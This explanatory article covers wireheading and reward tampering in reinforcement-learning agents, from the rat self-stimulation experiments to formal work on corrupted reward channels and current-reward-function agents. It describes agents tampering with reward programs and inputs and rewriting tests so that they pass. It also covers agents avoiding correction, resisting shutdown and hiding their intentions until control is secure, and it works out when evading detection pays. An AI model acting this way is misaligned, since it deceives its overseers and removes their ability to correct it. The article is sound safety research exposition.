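# Wireheading in agents that maximise a single reward signal, and the use of several evaluators to prevent it

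## Reward signals and the meaning of wireheading

Wireheading occurs when an AI system raises its score by taking control of whatever produces the score, instead of doing the task its designers wanted the score to measure. It is a concern for systems that try to maximise a single number. One proposed defence is to replace the single evaluator that produces this number with several. These evaluators are people, programs or models that make different errors and that the system cannot all influence in the same way. Both the concern and the defence come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions.

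### Agents, rewards and the discounted sum

Researchers call the learning system an agent. At each step the agent is in some state, or situation, and takes an action that helps determine the next state. It also receives a reward, a single number (a scalar) that measures how well it is doing. A policy is the rule that links states to actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that brought more reward become more frequent.

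A reward maximiser is an agent that chooses its actions to make the expected sum of its future reward as large as possible. Many versions of that sum count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a power of the discount factor, written γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

For example, a house robot might earn one point for each piece of litter it picks up over three steps. If it works along the hallway, it finds one piece per step, for rewards of 1, 1 and 1. If it goes to the kitchen, it finds nothing on the first step, one piece on the second and three on the third, for rewards of 0, 1 and 3. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the hallway is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 and the kitchen 0 + 0.9 + 2.43 = 3.33, so a reward maximiser goes to the kitchen. With γ = 0.5, the hallway is worth 1.75 and the kitchen 1.25, so it stays in the hallway.

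### How observed reward comes apart from intended reward

The reward signal is only a proxy for what the agent's designers want. The intended reward is the reward the designers would give if they saw the true situation and judged it correctly. The observed reward is the number the agent receives, and training uses only that number. The reward channel is everything between the state of the world and that number, and any part of it can fail.

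A cleaning robot's camera has to register the floor, and dirt on the lens can hide litter. A human or software evaluator then has to judge what the picture shows, but a room with litter under the rug looks just like a clean one. A reward program turns that judgement into points. The program may contain a bug, or it may correctly follow a bad rule. If the robot gets one point for each piece of litter it picks up, for example, it can get more points by tipping out its bin and starting again. A fault or an intrusion can also replace the number on its way to the place in memory where the learning algorithm reads it. Because good reward programs are hard to write, designers often train one on human feedback, and errors in the feedback then pass into every later reward.

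Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, wrote the gap as a function. Let Ṙ(s) be the true reward in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. A corruption function C, whose effect can differ from state to state, turns it into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C(s, Ṙ(s))

Their example is a house robot that discovers it gets the maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its reward sensor or overflows a memory buffer. C turns every true reward into 1 in the shower and leaves the true reward unchanged in a room where the sensor works. Ordinary noise is a milder problem because random errors cancel out over many readings, whereas the error in the shower is the same on every visit. That error can also be as large as the scale allows, with a true reward of 0 and an observed reward of 1, so assuming that the two never differ by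 much would exclude the cases that matter.

### From rat brains to reward signals

The name for the extreme case, wireheading, comes from brain research. In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University in Montreal, were testing whether electrical stimulation of a region deep in the brainstem would reinforce behaviour in rats. The rats mostly avoided the places where they had received it. Shizgal recounts in *Brain Stimulation Reward* that one electrode missed its target and ended up in the base of the forebrain. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds used a hand-held button to give that rat quarter-second pulses and noticed that it kept returning to the spot where it had received the last one.

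*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports experiments in which rats could press a lever to send current into their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, the lever delivered current for three hours and did nothing for another 30 minutes. The experimenters compared the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. At some sites in the brain, above all in the septal area near the middle, rats pressed frequently for as long as the lever delivered current. At others they avoided the lever, and at many the current made no difference.

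Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, measured the strength of the effect. A rat that got nothing for pressing the lever settled at about five presses an hour or fewer. Rats with an electrode in the rear of the hypothalamus commonly pressed around 5,000 times an hour. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the lever, and bore more painful shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear for a meal. But rats with electrodes further forward, in the telencephalon, slowed down considerably over long sessions.

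Shizgal credits the finding that rats forgot to eat to Routtenberg and Lindy in 1965, though AI papers tend to cite the 1954 work for it. In the 1965 experiment, rats could get food only in the chamber where strong stimulation was also available, and they worked for the current until they starved. Shizgal also doubts that pressing a lever proves that a rat feels pleasure. One account he reviews, which borrows from machine learning, is that the current falsely signals that things have turned out better than predicted. The brain therefore keeps raising the value it attaches to pressing, and the rat is "the victim of a hallucination of value". This account is a closer parallel for AI than one based on pleasure, since a reward signal can shape what a program does without the program feeling anything.

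The word came from science fiction. Boing Boing's *Wireheading* (2020) traces the AI usage to the novels of Larry Niven, where addicts run current into their pleasure centres. The coinage is usually dated to Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy", but that may be slightly too early. A contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* searched the text and found only "current addiction", while "wirehead" appeared in a 1973 story.

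AI writers borrowed the term "wireheading" for machines that trigger their own reward. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, found the first real examples in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to discover useful rules and revise its own. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it had contributed to a good result. One rule emerged that only searched for highly rated rules and listed itself among those that had proposed them, and its own rating rose sharply. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, likened the rat's lever to the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau, an imaginary device through which an agent's actions alter what it observes, including its reward. The comparison is imperfect because Olds and Milner installed the rat's wire, whereas the agents that worry AI researchers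 would find or make their own means of triggering reward.

### Wireheading, reward hacking and tampering

Reward hacking means getting high observed reward in any way the designers did not intend. Wireheading is a kind of reward hacking in which the agent raises its observed reward by taking control of the reward channel instead of doing the task.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) makes a finer distinction between reward function tampering and input tampering. Reward function tampering means changing the program that computes reward, or the feedback that trains that program. Interfering with the feedback is called feedback tampering, and the paper's example is a machine that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, which keeps its reward at the maximum. Input tampering leaves the program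 alone and changes the information it receives about the world, as when a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving.

They illustrate both reward function tampering and input tampering with a small grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there. In the version for reward function tampering, two numbers on the grid set the rewards for diamonds and rocks, and they start out wrong, with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects them. But the agent can step on the numbers to flip them, and the policy with the highest observed reward sets both to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. In the version for input tampering, the reward program takes as input only four squares near the agent. The agent can add fake diamonds to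 this input, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and it gets the most reward by covering all four squares with fakes and walking to the goal area.

Some changes to the channel are not tampering. A robot that turns its head, for instance, changes what its camera shows. Everitt and colleagues count a change to the inputs as tampering if it goes beyond the range the designers allowed for. They count an action as tampering with the reward function if it breaks the conditions under which the designers expected that function to turn out correct. They concede that the mathematics alone cannot determine what counts as tampering. The grid's two numbers, for example, are ordinary squares until someone decides to interpret them as a reward function.

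Authors also disagree about how the categories fit together. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as the subset of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is computed or observed. They keep the distinction because ordinary reward hacking calls for a better description of the task, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot get at its own reward signal. Everitt and colleagues instead separate tampering from "gaming" a reward function, where the agent exploits a badly chosen function without touching it, but later in the same paper they class input tampering as a kind of gaming. A robot gripper that moves between the camera and an object, so that it seems to have grasped the object, is hard to classify. Africa and Ting list it under reward hacking, but it resembles holding a picture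 in front of the camera, which Everitt and colleagues count as input tampering.

A forum post, *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, reserves the word for direct interference with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as overwriting the memory cell that holds the reward, and treats both kinds of tampering as separate things. One commenter would call all three wireheading. Yampolskiy uses the word much more broadly, to include counterfeit money and cheating in exams. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Stuart Armstrong says an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that was meant to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. This definition doesn't single out any part of the channel, but the requirement that the channel be narrow excludes some cases where a machine misunderstands its goal. If the goal is higher air pressure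 for the sake of better weather, a machine that pumps out carbon dioxide has misunderstood the goal, but it isn't wireheading, because it has changed the atmosphere and not merely the reading.

The textbook model treats the agent as separate from its environment and the reward as arriving through a fixed channel. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) starts from this idealised agent and moves by degrees to agents that are part of their environment and can modify their internal parts. The further an agent is from the textbook model, the more places there are where it can interfere with its reward.

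### Four cases

In 2016, Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it learned to score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The targets were real parts of the game, and the counter added them up correctly. This is reward hacking, but it is not wireheading under any of the narrower definitions because the agent did not tamper with the reward channel. The 2017 formalism of Everitt and colleagues cannot be used to distinguish the two, because it was built to unify such errors and treats both as states where observed reward exceeds true reward.

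Their example of the robot in the shower is harder to classify. They list it as a sensory error, separate from wireheading, which they illustrate with an intelligent agent that hijacks its reward channel. The difference seems to be purpose. A robot that wanders into the shower while cleaning has had an accident, but if it goes back every morning because the sensor fails there, it is controlling its reward and therefore wireheading on Armstrong's definition. The 2021 account of tampering requires only an action that disturbs the channel and so raises the reward, which means the return visits count as tampering even if the robot understands nothing about wiring. The kind of tampering depends on the fault. A short-circuited sensor gives the reward program false input, while a buffer overflow may overwrite the program's result.

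Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent that uses this bug to set its own score is so far a thought experiment. Everitt and colleagues class this behaviour as wireheading and hence as reward function tampering. Few would object to the first label, but the second is debatable because it depends on how the reward is computed. If the score counter is itself the reward program, the agent has tampered with that program. If a separate program reads the score from the game's memory and passes it on as reward, the agent has only given that program a false input, and has not wireheaded in the forum post's narrow sense.

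A coding model that rewrites its tests raises the same question in a more practical setting. Suppose its reward is the share of tests that its program passes. If it writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers, the tests still run as written, so this is reward hacking, like the boat's. If it edits the tests so that they pass whatever the code does, it has changed the program that computes its reward, which is reward function tampering and, on most definitions, wireheading. But programmers are supposed to edit test files, unlike the wiring of a reward sensor, and a model asked to update outdated tests to match a new specification is doing its job when it changes them. Whether an edit counts as wireheading therefore depends on what the designers allowed, which they may never have written down, and on which tests produce the reward. If the grader runs its own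 copy, which the model can't change, the edits don't raise the reward, but they leave misleading tests for the next person who works on the project.

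## Why controlling the reward channel can pay better than doing the task

The argument that a reward maximiser will wirehead has four premises:

1. The agent chooses the actions that maximise the expected sum of its future observed reward.
2. Some of the actions open to it change the reward channel.
3. Controlling the channel brings more observed reward than doing the task, even after the cost of gaining control and the risk of losing it.
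4. The agent can find this out, by trial and error or by reasoning, and can act on it.

If all four hold, the agent takes control of the channel, even when nothing malfunctions and the agent has no hostility towards its designers.

In the textbook model, the agent can't alter the reward channel, so it can get more reward only by changing what the channel measures. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), this model doesn't fit an AI system whose reward is a value in a computer's memory, because that computer is part of the world the system acts in. The paper's analogy is a bear trained to do tricks for fish, which does them as a cub but grows strong enough to take the fish without doing them.

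An agent may find it hard to discover that tampering would raise its reward. Developers who watch training closely would stop most attempts, so the agent might have to infer from its knowledge of computers and machine learning that changing a memory location would have this effect. According to the paper, this takes a lot of understanding, but skill at AI research is one of the abilities AI companies are trying to build. The argument also depends on the agent maximising observed reward, and whether trained models do so is an empirical question.

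### Reward as the goal and control as the means

An agent pursues a terminal goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. For a reward maximiser, the terminal goal is reward. Seizing the reward channel and doing the assigned task, such as picking up litter, are both instrumental goals, and the agent pursues whichever brings more reward. In principle, then, designers can prevent wireheading by making it yield less reward than the task. Once wireheading occurs, it may well be permanent, because an agent that has secured the maximum reward has no reason to go back to work.

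In *AIXIJS*, Aslanides (2016) demonstrated this on a small grid with a version of AIXI, a theoretical model of a maximally intelligent agent. The agent plans six steps ahead as it explores the grid for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets it alter its own sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶, the highest value the software could handle. Once that tile is within six steps, the agent stops searching and goes straight to it. From then on, every action gives the same maximum reward, and the agent does nothing useful.

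Nothing on that grid can undo the change. In an environment where something can, the agent still has to prevent it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that uses a bug in its text interface to replace its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, with one that always returns 1. The agent no longer needs to win at chess, but it must make sure nobody restores the old function.

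### The dominance lemma

Africa and Ting turned the claim that control pays more into a short proof. They call an action task-focused if it affects what the reward program observes only by changing the world. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and they make three assumptions:

- A wireheading action, a_w, brings an expected observed reward of 1 whatever the state of the world.
- Every task-focused action brings an expected observed reward of at most r, which is less than 1.
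- The wireheading action is available in every state.

The lemma is that a_w then beats every task-focused action, in every state and for every discount factor γ. The proof has three steps:

1. An agent that always chooses a_w collects 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). No reward exceeds 1, so no policy can do better.
2. An agent that takes one task-focused action and behaves optimally afterwards collects at most r now and γ/(1 − γ) later.
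3. The difference is at least 1/(1 − γ) − γ/(1 − γ) − r = 1 − r, which is greater than 0.

Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 per step by doing the task and 1 per step by tampering with the reward channel, and its discount factor is 0.9. Tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while doing the task at every step is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. Doing the task for one step and tampering from then on is worth 0.6 + 9 = 9.6, which is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 less than tampering from the start. This difference doesn't depend on the discount factor, so even an agent that counts only its next reward would tamper.

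The algebra is easy because the assumptions are strong. If honest work could earn the full reward of 1, tampering would have no advantage. Everitt and colleagues note a similar exception in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, where an agent has no reason to change a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. The assumption that a_w is always available also leaves out locks, delays and staff who might notice the tampering. In Africa and Ting's own case, which meets the assumptions, a language model writes an answer and then grades it, and the grade is its reward. The model can give itself the top grade however bad the answer is, a prediction they tested by training such models.

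*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) contains a similar result for agents that see only part of their environment. Its agent has a "rewire" action that fixes every future reward at one level, and under the paper's assumptions, taking that action beats any course of action without tampering. The same proposition covers shutdown, which brings zero reward from then on, so an optimal agent resists it whenever continuing to run has a higher value.

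### Delay and the risk of being caught

Tampering usually takes time. Suppose the agent spends k steps without reward before it gains control, and then receives 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, tampering is worth 0.9ᵏ × 10, compared with 6 for working. For any discount factor γ, tampering is worth more than working when γᵏ is greater than 0.6. At γ = 0.9, this allows a delay of up to four steps (0.9⁴ = 0.656, while 0.9⁵ = 0.590). At γ = 0.99, it allows up to 50.

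Now suppose the designers have probability p of catching the agent in the attempt and switching it off. Tampering then yields more expected reward than doing the task when (1 − p)γᵏ is greater than 0.6. If access is immediate, the agent accepts any risk below 40 per cent. If access takes four steps at a discount factor of 0.9, it accepts up to about 8.5 per cent.

The risk of discovery may instead last as long as the tampering. If the designers have probability q of discovering the tampering and switching off the agent after each step, immediate tampering is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)). The table gives the break-even points for a task reward of 0.6.

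| Discount factor | Value of always working | Value of tampering at once, without risk | Longest delay worth accepting | Highest risk per step worth accepting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2 | none | 67% |
| 0.9 | 6 | 10 | 4 steps | 7.4% |
| 0.99 | 60 | 100 | 50 steps | 0.67% |

An agent that gives more weight to the future will therefore go to more trouble to gain control, but it also has more to lose by getting caught. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk per step, tampering is worth about 50, which is less than the agent would get by working. But if 20 unrewarded steps of preparation would remove the risk, preparing and then tampering is worth about 82. If the agent can keep earning 0.6 per step while it prepares, this rises to about 93.

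*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that a capable agent has a motive for deception and self-preservation now if it might tamper with its reward later. People who notice the tampering may stop it, so the agent's best plan includes making sure that they can't. Until it has the power to do that, it should hide its intentions, stay in operation and behave well. The argument depends on the agent having a very long horizon and a realistic chance of making its control secure, and the paper describes its takeover scenario as speculative.

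If the designers respond to discovery only by repairing the channel and letting the agent carry on, an agent with immediate access loses nothing by trying to control the channel. With a discount factor of 0.9 and certain discovery after one step, it gets a reward of 1 and then goes back to work. This is worth 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, compared with 6 for doing the task throughout.

### Causal influence diagrams

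Researchers use causal influence diagrams to find which parts of a system an agent has reason to control, which the lemma doesn't show because it only compares payoffs. These diagrams represent a decision problem as shapes joined by arrows. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises (its utility) and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

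For example, a system that recommends posts may earn reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The diagram therefore has a path from the decision through the opinions to the reward, and the system may gain by making people more emotional and so easier to predict. Designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The new diagram has no arrow from changed opinions to reward, so the system gains nothing by changing them.

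In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues define this kind of incentive exactly. Take a variable X, such as the user's opinions, and a decision d that the agent could make. Let U be the agent's total utility. Let U′ be the utility it would get if X alone took the value that d would give it, with the agent's decision otherwise having its usual effects. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy,

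E[U′ | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes]

Here E is the expected value. In words, influencing X affects the agent's utility separately from its decision's other effects.

Their theorem is that a diagram allows an incentive to control X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent can't change X, and if no path leads from X to the utility, changing X makes no difference to the utility. In both cases U′ equals U. When the full path exists, the proof shows only that some set of numbers consistent with the diagram would produce the incentive. An arrow means that one thing can depend on another, but in a particular system it may not. A diagram can therefore prove that an agent has no instrumental goal of controlling something, but it can never prove that the agent has one. It also doesn't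 measure how strong an incentive is, and its conclusions are reliable only if its arrows are correct.

When the agent can alter its own reward function, the diagram contains two kinds of path from its first action A₁ to its next reward R₂:

A₁ → S₂ → R₂

A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

S₂ is the next state of the world, and Θ₂ is the reward function in force at that step. The designers want the agent to earn reward by influencing the state, but it can also do so by influencing the reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore say that tampering may be an instrumental goal.

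### Rocks and diamonds

Their grid of rocks and diamonds is a case where the incentive is real. The two numbers that the agent can flip enter the reward at each step as follows:

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The intended values are θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1, the reverse of the starting values. In a simplified version with one diamond and one rock, the agent has three main options.

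| What the agent does | θ_diamond | θ_rock | Brings to the goal area | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids the user and leaves the numbers alone | −1 | +1 | Rock | 1 | −1 |
| Lets the user correct the numbers | +1 | −1 | Diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Flips the diamond number | +1 | +1 | Both | 2 | 0 |

The observed reward gives no warning of tampering, since by that measure it is the best of the three.

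### The delusion box

An agent can also gain reward by tampering with its inputs. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary "delusion box" that every observation passes through before reaching the agent. At each step, the agent chooses both an ordinary action and a program for the box to run. The box's initial program leaves observations unchanged.

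They considered four idealised agents based on AIXI, which differ in what they maximise:

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises reward, which is part of its observations. It programs the box to show a reward of 1 at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent has to reach a goal, and it judges success by its observations alone. It programs the box to show the shortest series of observations that counts as success, if that is quicker than reaching the goal.
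- The prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It programs the box to show something predictable.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many theories about its environment as it can. It doesn't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations that it wrote itself.

The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't have to be certain that the box exists before using it. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it doesn't use the box. Using the box gives an expected reward of at least P per step. Ignoring it gives at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, generously assuming that the agent would get the maximum reward of 1 in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. If r̄ is 0.6, this threshold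 is about 71 per cent.

These results extend the problem beyond reward. An agent with a goal such as "reach the summit" will also deceive itself if it checks the goal against observations that it can fake. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents lose more by faking than a reinforcement-learning agent does, because they have to replace their observations and so blind themselves, while the reinforcement-learning agent overwrites only its reward.

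Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. In the special case they consider, the only alternative to the original code is a simple program that always receives a reward of 0. While the original code survives, the agent can use the box to get 1 at every step. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent built only to survive. They argue most of this informally rather than proving it, and no computer could run the ideal agents they describe. But the conclusion fits the chess example, in which the agent has only its altered utility function left to protect.

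### Scoring the future with the present reward function

The argument so far assumes that an agent scores each future step with whatever reward function will be running by then. At step 1, a standard agent maximises

R(S₂; Θ₂) + R(S₃; Θ₃) + …

where R(S₂; Θ₂) is the reward that the function Θ₂ gives to the state S₂. Designers could build an agent that instead maximises

R(S₂; Θ₁) + R(S₃; Θ₁) + …

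This agent scores every future it imagines with its current reward function, so flipping the diamond number no longer helps it. Under the grid's initial numbers, a goal area with one rock is worth 1, and one with a rock and a diamond is worth 0, even if the numbers on the grid have changed by then. The agent might do better if its current reward function were different, but that function was already in place before it acted.

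Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function (current-RF) optimisation. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it for the Gödel machine, a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent which judges changes to itself by its present utility function has an optimal policy that never changes that function. In 2016 Everitt and colleagues proved a stronger result. If the agent values the future in the right way, all of its optimal policies essentially leave its goals unchanged, so safety doesn't depend on which one it follows.

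The agent must be able to work out what reward its present function would give to a situation that hasn't happened, so the approach requires more than a stream of rewards. The blog post *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, describes a test on a grid where the agent can push words around to change the rules. The user wants diamonds, but there are more rocks. A standard agent soon learned to push the word for reward so that rocks counted, and then collected rocks. A second agent learned separately how to gather rocks and how to gather diamonds, and pursued whichever the rules currently rewarded. It left the word alone and collected diamonds. The standard agent earned more observed reward but did much worse at the task.

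### Why one version resists correction

A current-RF agent may have a different objective at each step, because its reward function can change. It might push rocks into the goal area and later drag them out to make room for diamonds. Economists and AI researchers call this behaviour time-inconsistent. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can deal with it.

A TI-considering agent (TI is short for time-inconsistency) takes into account that its later actions will serve its later reward function. If it now favours rocks and expects the user to change that, it can foresee that it will stop collecting rocks, which by its present standard is a loss. Its diagram contains the path

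A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

where the agent scores R₃ with the original function Θ₁. It therefore has reason to preserve its reward function. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid it leaves the numbers alone, but it also walks around the user and goes on gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues count avoiding the user as tampering, because the designers were relying on that correction. This version has therefore replaced one kind of tampering with another, and it is safe only if the first reward function was right.

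A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present reward function will govern all its later actions. This assumption is false, but it leads the agent to count a change to the reward function as neither a gain nor a loss. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid the user, so it passes by, the user corrects the reward function, and the agent gathers diamonds.

The proofs rely on assumptions about the reward function:

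- It is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- It is uninformative, meaning that it reveals nothing about how the world will change.
- It is state-based, meaning that the reward for a given moment depends on the state of the world then, and not on which reward function is in force.

When all three conditions hold, a TI-considering agent's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal for its reward function as long as the function is private and state-based. In practice, the conditions may fail for either kind of agent. For instance, the reward function isn't private if other agents can read it, and an agent may then change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, a TI-considering agent may make the change just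 to see the reaction.

Each version has an advantage over the other. The 2016 paper concluded that self-modification is harmless only if the agent anticipates its effects, since an agent that ignores them may damage its own goals by accident. In the 2021 paper, however, an agent accepts correction because it ignores those effects. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to the designers, who have to decide whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than being able to change it. Being able to change it seems more valuable for a first attempt, which will probably contain mistakes.

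*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a related method, which rewards the agent after it chooses an action but before the action takes effect. The reward then depends only on the present state, so any change the action makes to the agent's goal cannot affect that reward.

In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested the principle on agents that must learn their reward function from experience. Whenever the reward for an action differs enough from what the agent expected, their method simulates training with and without the new experience. It then scores the two resulting policies using the agent's current reward estimates, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary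 learners exploited loopholes of this kind. Agents with the check did about as well as agents trained on the intended reward, across four grids and three simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each.

The check depends on the agent first learning good values. On the grids, the agents first practised in versions without the loophole, and in the one grid without this practice, the check had no effect. It would also fail for the boat that circled a lagoon hitting targets if the agent already valued the targets. Because the agent judges every lesson by its current values, bad early values can become entrenched. The same weakness makes a TI-considering agent avoid the user.

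### Why input tampering remains possible

Current-RF optimisation scores the future with the agent's present reward function, but that function can still receive false information. An agent that covers its camera with pictures of diamonds gets a high score without changing its reward function. The diagram still has a path from action to observation to reward. Ring and Orseau make the same point about the Gödel machine, which could reject every change to its code and still use the delusion box.

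The agent does have one reason not to use the fake diamonds. If it sees the world through the same camera as the reward program, they hide things it may need to see. If it has its own camera, it loses nothing by covering the reward program's camera.

Everitt and colleagues discuss two remedies. One is to give the reward program access to the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In their small grid, such a program could reward only the exact sequence that delivers the diamond (one step up, then to the right, then stop). But a designer who can write down that sequence has no need for a learning agent. The other remedy, which Hibbard proposed, is to base reward on what the agent believes about the world rather than on what the camera shows. An agent that has just taped a picture of a diamond to the lens can predict what it will see when the picture comes off, so it should still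 believe that no diamond is there. For this to work, the reward program has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and the agent's observations have to be undistorted often enough to keep those beliefs accurate.

Opryshko and colleagues encountered this problem in a grid where the agent waters tomatoes. One tile holds a bucket that makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The check on new experiences stopped the agent from exploiting the bucket only when the researchers simulated the policies in a model that tracked the tomatoes' real state. They could supply that model because they had built the grid. An agent outside a simulation would have to learn such a model through sensors whose readings it may also be able to falsify.

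## Why an agent may not learn that reward stands for something else

Designers usually intend a reward to indicate something else, such as a clean room or a won game. An agent that doesn't already know its goal has to work out from the rewards what they refer to. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it can never establish that they refer to what the designers intended. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied the designers, and no observation can refute that.

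### The box, the camera and the paper

Their example is an imaginary box whose screen shows how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. The number is always correct, so the designers can easily specify what they want. A camera points at the screen, a program reads the digits in the picture, and the agent receives the result as its reward. The agent has to learn how its actions affect that reward.

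Two hypotheses fit the agent's experience equally well. The distal hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box. The proximal hypothesis is that reward equals the number the camera sees, which is closer to the agent's own computation. The two numbers match as long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, so even a million more ordinary rewards would not change the odds between the hypotheses.

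The agent can test the distal hypothesis against the proximal one by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1. The distal hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the proximal hypothesis predicts a reward of 1. The agent receives 1, because its reward comes through the camera, so it has to abandon the distal hypothesis even if it was 99 per cent sure of it. No experiment can have the opposite result, since the agent never receives a reward that bypasses its reward channel. From then on it tries to maximise the number in front of the camera, which is easier to do with a sheet of paper than by improving the world.

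Cohen dislikes calling this behaviour "specification gaming" because the name implies that a more careful specification would prevent it. The boat that circled a lagoon had a badly chosen score, but the number on the box is exactly what the designers want. Giving the agent its goal in words is not enough either. Language models follow written instructions, but developers train them to do so with rewards, which raises the same question about what those rewards stand for.

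### Four assumptions that lead to tampering

Cohen explained the paper's six assumptions in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. Four of them lead to tampering, and the other two make it dangerous to people.

One assumption behind the wireheading argument is that a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, each played 50 times, an agent has to guess early in each game what earns points, test the guess and then act on it. The main objection is that training selects agents by their reward but does not necessarily make them pursue it. A breeder can keep the best dog from every litter without any dog knowing or caring about the selection. Evolution likewise selected people for leaving descendants, yet few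 people make that their aim.

Cohen replies that an agent which learns its task as it goes must treat some observation as evidence about its goal, whatever we call that observation, and can interfere with it. He also considers evolution a slow optimiser that learns only from real lives. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also test behaviour in imagined situations, such as a world with sperm banks. His reply is strongest for agents that keep learning their goals after training. It is weaker for an agent whose goal is already fixed. Such an agent could work out what would bring reward and still not pursue it, as a person can know that a drug would feel good and refuse it.

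Another assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and so understands the value of information. The best counterexample is an agent that Cohen himself designed to avoid risky tests. But he thinks ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce agents that value information, unless designers make a special effort to prevent it.

The agent must also not start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. A chess program probably would, because "reward comes from winning" is far simpler than a theory about a planet, a computer and a program that evaluates the board. A rational chess agent therefore wouldn't spend any time on the second theory. Cohen accepts this but argues that an agent working in the wider world already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

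One of Cohen's interviewers suggested that the designers could strengthen the bias during training by putting paper in front of the camera themselves and pressing a button to mark those rewards as false. But the agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is only slightly more complex than the original, and an agent that held it would still have a reason to put paper in front of the camera. Cohen thought that many such complications might make the proximal hypothesis too elaborate for the agent to consider, and he wanted researchers to investigate the idea.

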